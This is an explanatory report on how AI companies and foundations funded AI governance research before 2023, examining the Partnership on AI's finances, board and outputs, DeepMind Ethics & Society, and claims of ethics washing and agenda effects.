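# Industry-funded AI policy research before 2023 and its effect on governance agendas

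## AI governance research before 2023 and the claims made about company money

AI governance research covers the rules, institutions and norms that direct artificial intelligence or should direct it. It includes AI ethics work aimed at policy. Between about 2014 and 2022 the subject grew from a side interest of a few philosophers and computer scientists into a field with its own conferences and university centres, and the companies building AI paid for much of that growth. By 2019 some academics were accusing those companies of using the money to hold off regulation. Other critics later made nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies had encouraged talk of catastrophe.

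Few people worked on AI governance, and they had little in common. The AI Now Institute at New York University studied systems already in use. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* dealt with machines far more capable than people, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also gave rise to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, GovAI's director Allan Dafoe said it had almost a dozen people. Computer scientists were meanwhile building a literature on algorithmic fairness. In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, traces this literature to a 2012 paper by Microsoft scientists.

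### The field's description of itself

Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), describes the field as its Oxford researchers saw it. It defines AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, meaning systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. This is narrower than the definition above. A study of bias in a hiring tool is AI governance research under the broader definition but would barely feature in Dafoe's agenda.

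To motivate the work, he asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading laboratory concludes that a major effort lasting 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman ability in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. He then asked which deployment plans would be safe, what governments should be told, and what agreements would stop firms and countries from racing each other. He sorted such questions into three clusters and explained them by comparison with building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI could do, how soon, and how much safety would cost, much as a builder would study the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics covers the different aims of firms, governments, publics and researchers, who are like people who want different things from the city. Ideal governance is the master plan, the institutions people would build if they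 could cooperate.

The agenda lists four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance and automated persuasion could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could provoke a great-power war, possibly a nuclear one, or speed up a crisis until nobody can manage it. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. Competition could also slowly erode values as each actor trades them for power.

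Dafoe wrote that he concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave them priority. Many of these readers belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. He added that his focus did not necessarily make extreme risks the most important ones. GovAI's funders, whom he thanked in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, included the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. None of them was an AI company, but foundations also have preferences, so foundation-funded work is not a neutral standard for judging company-funded work.

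### Why few funders paid for work on advanced AI

Dafoe explained the neglect in economic terms. The harms fall on other countries and later generations, so nobody with a budget captures the benefit of preventing them. He thought scholars tend to neglect questions whose answers don't directly add to some actor's profit or power.

Two grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave more practical reasons. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky reviewed the other funders in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and identified one large private donor, Elon Musk. Musk had paid for most of a three-year grant programme at the Future of Life Institute and had since turned his time and much of his money to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Some government funders were interested but seemed to work under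 heavy constraints. Few funders plan around timelines as uncertain as Karnofsky's. Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years, but thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later added a less obvious difficulty in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. A funder may not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty." For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Such doubt often kept Open Philanthropy from prioritizing a goal, even though it wanted to spend money in this area.

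### Company money and its channels

Company money means spending by AI firms or large technology firms on AI governance research, whether as donations, grants, sponsorship or salaries. A founder's personal giving, such as Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, is a separate category. An independent funder is a foundation, public body or individual donor that is not an AI company, though it may have close ties to one. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, run from MIT and Harvard, counts as independent despite such ties. It drew most of its money from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and from Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board, and its first director had led global public policy on AI at Google, according to Ochigame.

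Company money reached researchers through four channels. Large technology companies jointly funded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit they announced in September 2016. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, launched the research unit DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017. Several firms employed policy and ethics researchers directly. Firms also gave grants and sponsorship to universities and institutes. Amazon, for example, co-funded a programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation.

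### Responsible deployment and catastrophic risk

Responsible deployment covers issues with systems in use or close to it, such as bias, transparency, privacy, effects on labour and manipulated media. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Writers of the period usually spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues instead. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that those labels conflated four things: how capable a system is, and how distant, how certain and how extreme its effects are. They classed AI Now's research as dealing with the immediate effects of current systems. GovAI's research dealt mostly with distant effects, but of systems ranging from present-day to very advanced ones.

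Research on whether to publish dangerous findings belongs under both headings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news, and then released the model in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that it depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether a defence exists that people can easily adopt. Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. Publishing how to make a new biological virus may not help them, since some viruses are hard to vaccinate against. They judged that openness probably improves security less in AI than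 in software.

Their list of misuses includes facial recognition aimed at vulnerable groups and algorithms that amplify bias, both deployment topics. Yet the decision to publish matters more as the possible harm grows, and they expected more powerful technology to create new opportunities for misuse. Companies funded work on the same problem. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on biosecurity, covered surveillance and deepfakes alongside accidents and malicious use, and recommended that conferences set up a separate review of papers for risk.

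### What the competing claims predict

One account of the spending is that companies filled a gap by paying for work that would otherwise not have happened. Karnofsky's survey makes this plausible for advanced AI, where he found few other funders. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology firms' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, but acknowledge that most of the work the technology firms funded brought tangible advances. If the gap-filling account is right, the topics companies funded should have had few funders beforehand, and independent spending on them should not have dropped as company spending rose. When a company closed a programme, the work should have stopped rather than moved elsewhere.

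Another claim is that companies steered research away from catastrophic risk. This would be an agenda effect, in which funding changes the questions a field or government takes up. Dafoe's remark about profit suggests a mechanism. Customers and regulators complain about bias now, so research on bias is much more useful to a firm than research on a hazard that may be decades away. Cynthia Dwork, lead author of the 2012 fairness paper, told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged the work because the firm was developing an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Such decisions could shift the wider agenda without anyone intending it. Abdalla and Abdalla expressly decline to allege intent and argue that researchers adapt their proposals to what they expect a funder to like.

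If this claim is true, catastrophic risk should make up a smaller share of company-funded work than of independently funded work. That difference alone would prove little, because firms and universities may simply divide the labour by studying different topics, a possibility that *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) raises. It would be better evidence if researchers changed their topics after taking company money.

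Other critics think the companies steered research away from binding regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing", that firms fund talk of ethics to look responsible and put off binding rules. Ochigame makes the charge more precise by distinguishing three ways a government can respond to a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost firms little, or restrict and even ban it. He argues that firms accept the first two and funded research that made them look sufficient.

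If the claim is right, company-funded authors will recommend tests for bias where independent authors recommend a ban, and the difference will be largest for products the funders sell. Facial recognition is a fair test, because Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were all in that market. The risk scores that judges use before trial are a useful contrast, since none of the major firms in the Partnership on AI (PAI) sold them. Ochigame took part in the events he describes and quotes internal emails, so his account is stronger evidence of what people said than of what the money caused. He reports that the companies' ethics initiatives often cited research supported by the MIT-Harvard fund, which was not company money. Either personal ties to the industry have much the same effect as its grants, or these ideas spread without either.

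AI laboratories also get credit or blame for fostering research on catastrophic risk. A favorable explanation is that some of their staff believed in the danger and worked on it. Dafoe's acknowledgements thank Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and Muehlhauser lists several OpenAI reports among the work he found helpful. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues instead that AI executives talk up future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms and from laws against them. It adds that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the White House's 2016 report on the "long-term concerns" about human-level AI, so the subject had reached government well before 2023, the date Kayser-Bril gives for the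 campaign.

The two versions differ on timing. If the concern is sincere, it should date from a laboratory's founding and stay with particular laboratories regardless of what legislators do. If it is a strategy of distraction, it should intensify as binding rules approach and appeal to any firm with a lot to lose from them. Executives' statements before 2023 fit sincere concern better, though they are thin evidence. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018.

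### An invented example

Several of these claims can be true at once. Suppose independent funders pay for 100 projects, 10 of them on catastrophic risk, and companies then pay for 300 more, 15 of them on catastrophic risk. The number of such projects rises from 10 to 25, while their share of the field falls from 10% to 6.25%. If nobody else would have paid for the 15, companies filled a gap. They also produced an agenda effect, because their funding changed the balance of the field. Someone who wants more research on catastrophic risk should be pleased, but a legislator's aide who picks up reports at random is now less likely to find one on the subject.

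The topic's share of all projects falls whenever companies devote a smaller fraction of their projects to it than independent funders do. In the example, companies devote 5% of their projects to the topic, which is 15 projects. They would have needed 30 to keep its share of the field at 10%.

Company money can also cause displacement, drawing people or attention away from work that would otherwise have happened elsewhere. If companies hire away the researchers behind half of the original 10 projects and nobody replaces them, five projects lapse and the net gain from company money shrinks from 15 projects to 10.

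| Case | Projects on catastrophic risk | All projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent funders alone | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Companies add 300 projects | 25 | 400 | 6.25% |
| Companies also hire away half of the original 10 | 20 | 395 | 5.1% |
| No hiring away, but 15 more company projects count under both headings | 40 | 400 | 10% |

Company money reduces the amount of work on a topic only if more independent projects end than companies add. If the companies had paid for 4 projects on catastrophic risk instead of 15, the same five departures would have left 9 projects, one fewer than at the start.

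Counting every project as equal may understate the loss. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites evidence from Jurowetzki and colleagues that the academics most likely to leave for industry were those who worked in deep learning and those whose work had the most impact. Papers also differ in how much attention they get. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI research from 2020 to March 2025, a period that runs well past 2022. It counts 1,527 company papers with 119,845 citations and 3,578 academic papers with 78,858. Companies produced 30% of the papers and drew 60% of the citations, about three and a half times as many per paper. If that ratio held in the example before companies hired anyone away, catastrophic risk would get 5.4% of readers' attention instead of 6.25%.

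The last row of the table depends on how researchers classify projects. Suppose 15 of the companies' other projects resemble the work on publication rules, which concerns both deployment and catastrophic risk. A researcher who counts those 15 under both headings will count 30 company projects on catastrophic risk out of 300 and find no fall in the share.

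## The Partnership on AI and how its member companies paid for it

Competing firms jointly funded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a charity, and gave outsiders half the seats on its board. Most company money, by contrast, went from one firm to its own staff or to researchers it had picked. PAI's founders wanted it to develop best practices for AI and to give companies, universities and campaign groups a place to talk. Terah Lyons ran PAI from 2017 until January 2021, when Rebecca Finlay took over.

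### From company accounts to researchers' salaries

The Partnership on AI (PAI) started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google. Google shared its place with its subsidiary DeepMind. PAI later admitted other organisations as partners. Every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. An older page, PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, calls these payments "membership dues" and mentions none for non-profits or universities.

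PAI treats its "primary" corporate funding as general operating support. The payments are legally unearmarked charitable contributions, so a company receives no goods or services in return and cannot tie its payment to a project. Amazon, for instance, could not use its annual contribution to commission a paper on deepfakes. PAI says the rule is meant to stop companies from gaining undue influence over its agenda or programmes.

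The Partnership on AI (PAI) then spent most of the money on staff. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists 38 employees and $5.7 million in salaries and benefits, out of $8.5 million in total spending. PAI gave out only $0.2 million in grants. It therefore paid its researchers from a common pool, and none of them depended on a single company for a job.

At least one company also paid for a particular project. Partnership on AI's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) announced a fellowship on diversity and inclusion "underwritten by DeepMind". PAI hired the fellow in July 2020 and, with DeepMind, began studying why women and members of minorities leave AI teams. The topic was unflattering to AI employers, but DeepMind had still tied its money to a particular topic. PAI's later description of its finances, in *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), has no obvious place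 for such a payment, because it separates "specific project funds", which come with agreed outputs, from corporate contributions, which it classes as general support.

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. The founding companies held six seats at first, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in one of them, and PAI recruited six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy. The board approves the overall research and strategic framework and every new partner. According to PAI, directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects, even when the findings go against the founding companies' commercial interests.

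This rule covers findings but not the choice of subject. A director who never reads a draft can still vote for a framework with no programme on, say, market power, so PAI could follow its rules fully and still affect the agenda. If the board decides by majority, its equal split between companies and non-profits means that neither side can adopt a programme that the whole other side opposes.

Outsiders can do little to check whether directors stayed out of project work. PAI publishes its members' names but rarely discloses which of them contributed to a position paper, as VentureBeat (2020) reported. There is some evidence that staff worked independently. Deborah Raji, a 2019 fellow known for auditing commercial facial recognition systems, said she could pursue her research interests freely. PAI selected that remark for its annual report, which weakens it as evidence, but hiring Raji would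 be an odd choice for an organisation trying to shield its members' products.

The AI laboratories had people on PAI's board from the start. The directors in its 2017 filing include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. OpenAI was still a non-profit, so Amodei would have counted towards the non-profit half of the board, but by 2019 PAI listed OpenAI among its industry partners. The 2018 filing lists Suleyman but not Amodei, and Thore Graepel, also of DeepMind, appears in 2019 and 2020. Since the board included people from laboratories that worked on catastrophic risk, a lack of such members does not explain any neglect of the problem by PAI.

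### What the tax filings record

US charities file annual returns that anyone can inspect. The news organisation ProPublica collects them, and the figures in the table come from its *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
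| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.30 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.03 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 5.76 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| Total | 42.93 | 36.03 | |

Over the six years, PAI received about $42.9 million in contributions and about $1.2 million from rent, fees and other income. It spent about $36.0 million, which left it with $8.1 million at the end of 2022.

In 2017 and 2018, PAI recorded $17.7 million in contributions but spent $3.8 million. Accounting rules may exaggerate the gap, since a US charity normally books a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. Every year from 2019 until 2024, PAI spent more than it took in. Between 2019 and 2022 it drew $5.7 million from its reserves, which covered about 18% of its spending.

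Those reserves gave PAI some protection from its funders, because it could lose a large contributor and keep going for a while. Donors had restricted the use of only $1.28 million of the $12.0 million it held at the end of 2020. PAI lost some paying members. Excluding news media, it listed 22 companies as partners in 2019, 17 in 2020 and 15 in 2021. Baidu, the only Chinese company among them, left citing financial constraints, according to IndiaAI.

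The $42.9 million includes foundation grants as well as company money. At one point the Partnership on AI (PAI) named six foundations as current funders: Ford, Knight, MacArthur, Sloan, Luminate and Pivotal Ventures. Two have ties to the technology industry. Pierre Omidyar of eBay founded Luminate, and Melinda French Gates, whose fortune comes from Microsoft, founded Pivotal Ventures. MacArthur also had a voice in running PAI, since its Eric Sears was vice chair of the board under Microsoft's Eric Horvitz.

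None of the filings clearly separates company money from foundation money, and charities like PAI need not publish their donors' names. The 2020 return splits $7.72 million of income, including about $0.4 million that ProPublica lists as rent, into $4.78 million, $1.79 million and $1.15 million. The form sorts contributions by type, such as membership dues, government grants and other gifts. A founding grant from Apple and a grant from Ford could both count as other gifts, so the split does not show the companies' share.

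Foundation records give a minimum for the contributions that did not come from companies. *Program areas at Partnership on AI*, a page by Cause IQ, which compiles charity filings, lists 2022 grants of $250,000 from MacArthur, $200,000 from Knight and $125,000 from Ford, and mentions three more grants. The three listed grants total $575,000, or 10% of PAI's contributions that year. If PAI booked them in 2022, companies supplied at most 90%. The companies' share in earlier years could be higher or lower, and $42.9 million is best read as a ceiling on their contributions for the whole period.

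MacArthur's grant was for general operations, Knight paid for standards on the use of AI in journalism, and Ford paid to give workers a voice in how AI develops. Independent funders were thus earmarking money for responsible deployment, while most company money had no earmark. This complicates the idea that companies steered PAI towards that work.

### How PAI chose its topics

PAI began with six broad "thematic pillars": fairness, transparency and accountability; safety-critical AI; labour and the economy; social and societal influences; collaboration between people and AI systems; and AI for social good. *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's tenth-anniversary timeline, records that it set up working groups in 2018 to choose priorities within the first four.

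The safety group first met at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft and Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, according to Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco*. Eckersley later joined PAI's staff, and the 2019 filing shows that he earned slightly more than Lyons. His move is consistent with displacement, since a campaign group lost a senior scientist to an organisation funded largely by companies. It is less clear that any work was lost, because Eckersley had already helped lead the safety group while at EFF.

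The group's charter, the Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, calls safety an urgent question in both the short and longer term. In the short term, its members worried about medicine, transport, engineering and computer security, where AI systems have to behave safely in uncertain or hostile conditions. They wrote that, in the longer term, more capable technologies would need "social and technical foundations" to keep them predictable and in line with the needs and values of the people they affect. They also asked who should define safety, how far users and regulators should influence developers' choices, and whether certification could help.

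The charter's list of topics is narrower than its opening. It proposes work on attacks against deployed systems, ways to measure safety and predictability, computer security, shared data and human factors. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. As Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinction shows, a harm can be distant without being extreme, so the group's longer-term question left room for research on catastrophic risk but did not commit anyone to it.

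After the working groups, PAI chose projects by how timely they were, what its partners could add and how much effect the work might have. Those criteria favour problems that members already face. By 2020 its research mainly covered machine learning documentation, labour, media integrity, fairness and safety. In October 2020 Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies. A committee of the US House of Representatives had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founders of PAI, were monopolies. PAI did have a "shared prosperity" project on spreading the gains from AI more widely.

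### What PAI produced

PAI started ABOUT ML in 2019 to make documentation of machine learning systems standard across the industry. Developers would record how they built a system and how others should use it, so that buyers, auditors and the public could examine it. PAI published a revised reference document and an online library in 2021. In 2022 it ran three pilots, with the UN's humanitarian affairs office and the companies Intuit and Biologit.

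PAI's most critical work was on criminal justice. In a 2019 report, it found that the tools US courts use to score risk were immature and called on authorities to meet baseline requirements before using them further. In a second paper, in April 2020, it argued that officials should not use a tool called PATTERN to choose which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again, and the US attorney general, William Barr, had told prison officials to consider its score among other factors. PAI objected partly because PATTERN was designed to predict arrests after release, not during home confinement in a pandemic. It also pointed out that an earlier version had put 30% of white men in the lowest risk category, but only 7% of African American men.

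SafeLife, from 2019, is a simulated environment in which researchers train artificial agents to complete tasks without needless destruction. In October 2020 PAI added a benchmark so that research teams could compare their results. SafeLife is technical rather than governance research, but it is the PAI project closest to the problem of controlling advanced systems.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports of AI failures that caused harm or nearly did. PAI compared it to aviation authorities' accident records. A product manager planning a translation service can search it and find the case of a man whom police reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Staff had started the project because they could find no comprehensive record of such failures, which is modest evidence that it filled a gap.

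*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, PAI's 2021 paper on publication norms, made six recommendations to three groups in the research community on anticipating harm before they publish. *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had contributed to the paper, endorsed it in an editorial. As a follow-up in 2022, PAI, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London asked conference organisers how well ethics reviews and impact statements were working, according to PAI's *Safety Critical AI*.

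Other projects dealt with manipulated media, explainable AI and the working conditions of people who label training data. PAI also urged governments to make visas easier for AI researchers to get. It argued that existing rules worsened inequality and limited the exchange of ideas, but the change would also have helped its corporate members recruit.

### Sorting the outputs by topic

PAI's anniversary timeline allows a rough count of its output. It lists eight resources that PAI published or launched between 2018 and 2022, excluding meetings, appointments, new committees, citations and pilots of existing work. All eight date from 2019 to 2021, since the 2018 entries cover working groups and a meeting, and the 2022 entries describe how others used earlier work.

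| Resource | Year | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI Collaboration Framework and case studies | 2019 | Responsible deployment |
| AI Incident Database | 2020 | Responsible deployment |
| Paper against using PATTERN | 2020 | Responsible deployment |
| Principles for labelling manipulated media | 2020 | Responsible deployment |
| Guidance on hiring data workers | 2021 | Responsible deployment |
| Publication norms | 2021 | Both |
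| ABOUT ML reference document and library | 2021 | Responsible deployment |
| Paper on fairness and demographic data | 2021 | Responsible deployment |

All eight concern responsible deployment, and one (12.5%) also concerns catastrophic risk. The Incident Database could count under both headings. Its reports describe systems in use, but PAI ran it under the safety programme, and a record of accidents might help people prevent larger ones. Counting it under both would raise the share to 25%.

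The result depends heavily on which resources PAI chose to list. PAI compiled the timeline in 2026 to celebrate its first ten years, and it had good reason to choose work that companies and governments had since taken up. The list omits SafeLife and the 2019 report on risk scores. Adding both brings the total to ten resources, of which three, or 30%, concern catastrophic risk if SafeLife and the Incident Database each count under both headings. Adding other omitted work, such as a 2021 agenda on AI and jobs, would lower the share again.

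A count also gives a short paper the same weight as a database. Spending would be a better measure, but PAI reported its programme expenses on the 2020 return as a single sum of $5.3 million. Even so, on any reasonable reading of the list, catastrophic risk was at most a minority interest at PAI before 2023.

Company influence is one possible explanation. But the foundations that earmarked grants also chose deployment topics, as did many of the non-profit partners in their own work. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both prioritised catastrophic risk, were partners alongside about 50 other non-profits. An organisation looking for common ground among such members would probably have focused on deployment even if no companies had belonged to it.

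### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, a digital rights organisation that wanted stricter rules for existing technology, left PAI more publicly than any other critic. It resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member and published its resignation letter. Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI, and said it had seen no sign that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

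The letter also described a disagreement about policy. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the law should forbid outright. It rejected approaches based on ethics, risk grading or letting firms test products under relaxed rules. It was campaigning for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never take such a position. The letter does not mention catastrophic risk.

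In 2020 companies were already a small minority of PAI's members, with 17 industry partners alongside 52 non-profits, 26 academic institutions and 3 media organisations. Access Now's complaint about a shrinking role was therefore about influence rather than membership numbers. The American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, which also campaigned for bans on facial recognition, were still on PAI's partner list the following February.

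PAI's treatment of facial recognition, which Amazon and other founders sold, supports the claim that company money steers research away from binding rules. PAI published an educational guide to facial recognition in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. In the same year, it told the US government not to use PATTERN, a tool for predicting recidivism that no large member sold.

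Lyons offered another explanation, telling VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always best placed to take a stance. That may be true, but a body that tries to build consensus will also find it much easier to oppose products that none of its members sell. PAI could therefore have stayed silent on facial recognition without anyone at Amazon asking it to. The comparison covers only two technologies, and PAI's position on risk scores in general was milder than its position on PATTERN, since in 2019 it had asked for minimum requirements rather than a ban.

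### What companies adopted

Lyons also answered the charge that companies had not changed, saying that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and that shifting industry practice would take longer. She cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes as an early sign of progress. She said that work on fairness had also influenced companies, but declined to name them.

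In 2021 PAI published guidance on "data enrichment", the labelling and checking of training data, which companies often leave to contract workers. More than 30 people from the field, including staff from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped shape it in five workshops. DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022, the clearest case before 2023 of a member company changing its practice because of PAI. The guidance concerned the treatment of workers, which a company focused only on its image could have ignored.

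Also in 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) cited the publication norms when it released its language model OPT-175B. PAI says the paper informed the release, but a citation is weaker evidence than adoption, since Meta might have released the model in the same way without the paper. PAI also says that conversations among its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a technical standards group that develops ways to record where a picture or video came from.

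These examples weaken Access Now's claim that PAI had no effect on companies, though nearly all of them came after the letter. They do not address the group's objection about red lines, because DeepMind and Meta acted voluntarily and neither had to give up a product. PAI is also the source for most of these claims, and it had a strong incentive to report successes and leave out companies that ignored its advice.

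### Foundation models and the tenth anniversary

PAI's agenda moved closer to catastrophic risk in 2023. That year it published guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It also held its first policy forum, in New York, and continued the discussion at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. By 2024, PAI's shared agenda included questions about the safe development of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The filing for 2024 lists a head of AI safety among PAI's best-paid staff.

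Several things could explain why PAI published this guidance in 2023. Public concern had risen after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, members such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were now selling these models, and governments were considering rules for them. PAI's safety group had already raised the longer-term question in 2018, but PAI published guidance on it only after the technology was on the market.

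The Partnership on AI (PAI) kept its old programmes alongside the new work. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists the same five focus areas as in 2020. In 2023 PAI also issued guidelines on sharing the economic gains from AI and a framework for responsible use of synthetic media. Sixteen organisations, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, later reported on how they had applied the media framework. Those reports are more evidence of use than PAI could show for any of its earlier work, although the organisations were reporting on themselves.

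For its tenth anniversary in 2026, PAI adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 that centres on trust in the AI supply chain, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. PAI also announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a public tracker where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI responsible, and an annual report on whether those actions produce results. PAI calls the report independent, but a working group of PAI members and outsiders will guide its methods and editorial direction, so member organisations may help decide how their own records are judged.

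## DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit

A year after helping found the Partnership on AI, DeepMind opened its own research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society (DMES), in October 2017. Its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), explained in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit was meant to make it easier for technologists to act ethically, and for society to foresee and shape the effects of AI. It would do its own research and fund research elsewhere. Sean Legassick was a technology consultant, and Verity Harding had worked as a policy manager at Google and as a government adviser.

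DMES started with about eight staff and planned to have around 25 within a year, according to WIRED UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017). Its six research themes were fairness, privacy and transparency; AI's effects on the economy; accountability and governance; managing AI risk; values and morality in AI; and using AI to address the world's big problems. Most of these concern responsible deployment. But BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* reported that DMES also asked at its launch how people could stay in control as AI systems begin to interact with one another, which bears on catastrophic risk.

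### Why DeepMind wanted its own unit

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who championed DMES in public, also argued that the unit would fill a gap, telling WIRED UK that it would do work he did not see "happening elsewhere". The economist Diane Coyle, one of its outside advisers, said that universities and most research funders reward people for staying within one discipline. She thought existing funders made it hard to combine economics, philosophy and computer science, which is a different gap from the shortage of funders that Karnofsky described.

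Other institutions were already doing research of this kind, though. At its launch, DMES named two of them as partners, the AI Now Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017).

DeepMind also had a reputation to repair. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. DMES opened three months later, but DeepMind had been preparing it for 18 months, since about April 2016. *New Scientist* exposed the data deal that same year, so the timing doesn't show whether DeepMind created the unit to repair its reputation.

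The unit's design gave sceptics a better argument. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported no indication that DMES would examine DeepMind's own work, and The Verge reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with the product teams. DMES could therefore study racial bias in American court software without examining DeepMind's hospital app. Suleyman, however, said he wanted specialists in-house so that they could advise research and software teams directly.

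### Principles, fellows and staff

DMES adopted five principles, which Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists as social benefit, rigorous and evidence-based research, transparency and openness, diversity and interdisciplinarity, and collaboration and inclusion. Under the openness principle, according to Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit*, grants would be unrestricted, DMES would not try to influence the results of studies it commissioned, and researchers who worked with it would disclose its funding.

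DeepMind's one exception was that it might not reveal how much it had paid for a project, though it would always reveal that it had funded it. Readers would then know about a conflict of interest, but could not tell whether DeepMind had paid a few thousand pounds for a workshop or five years of a department's salaries.

An unrestricted grant can still favour a subject, because a company that wants more research on explaining algorithms can fund someone who already does that research.

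Six unpaid outside fellows advised the unit, and none signed a non-disclosure agreement. They included Nick Bostrom, Coyle, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute. Coyle said the job involved reviewing research, joining workshops and giving feedback, and that she could say what she liked. The fellows had little to lose by criticising DeepMind, but she did not describe any power to start or stop projects. Bostrom welcomed the unit but said it would be worrying if only one voice spoke on these issues.

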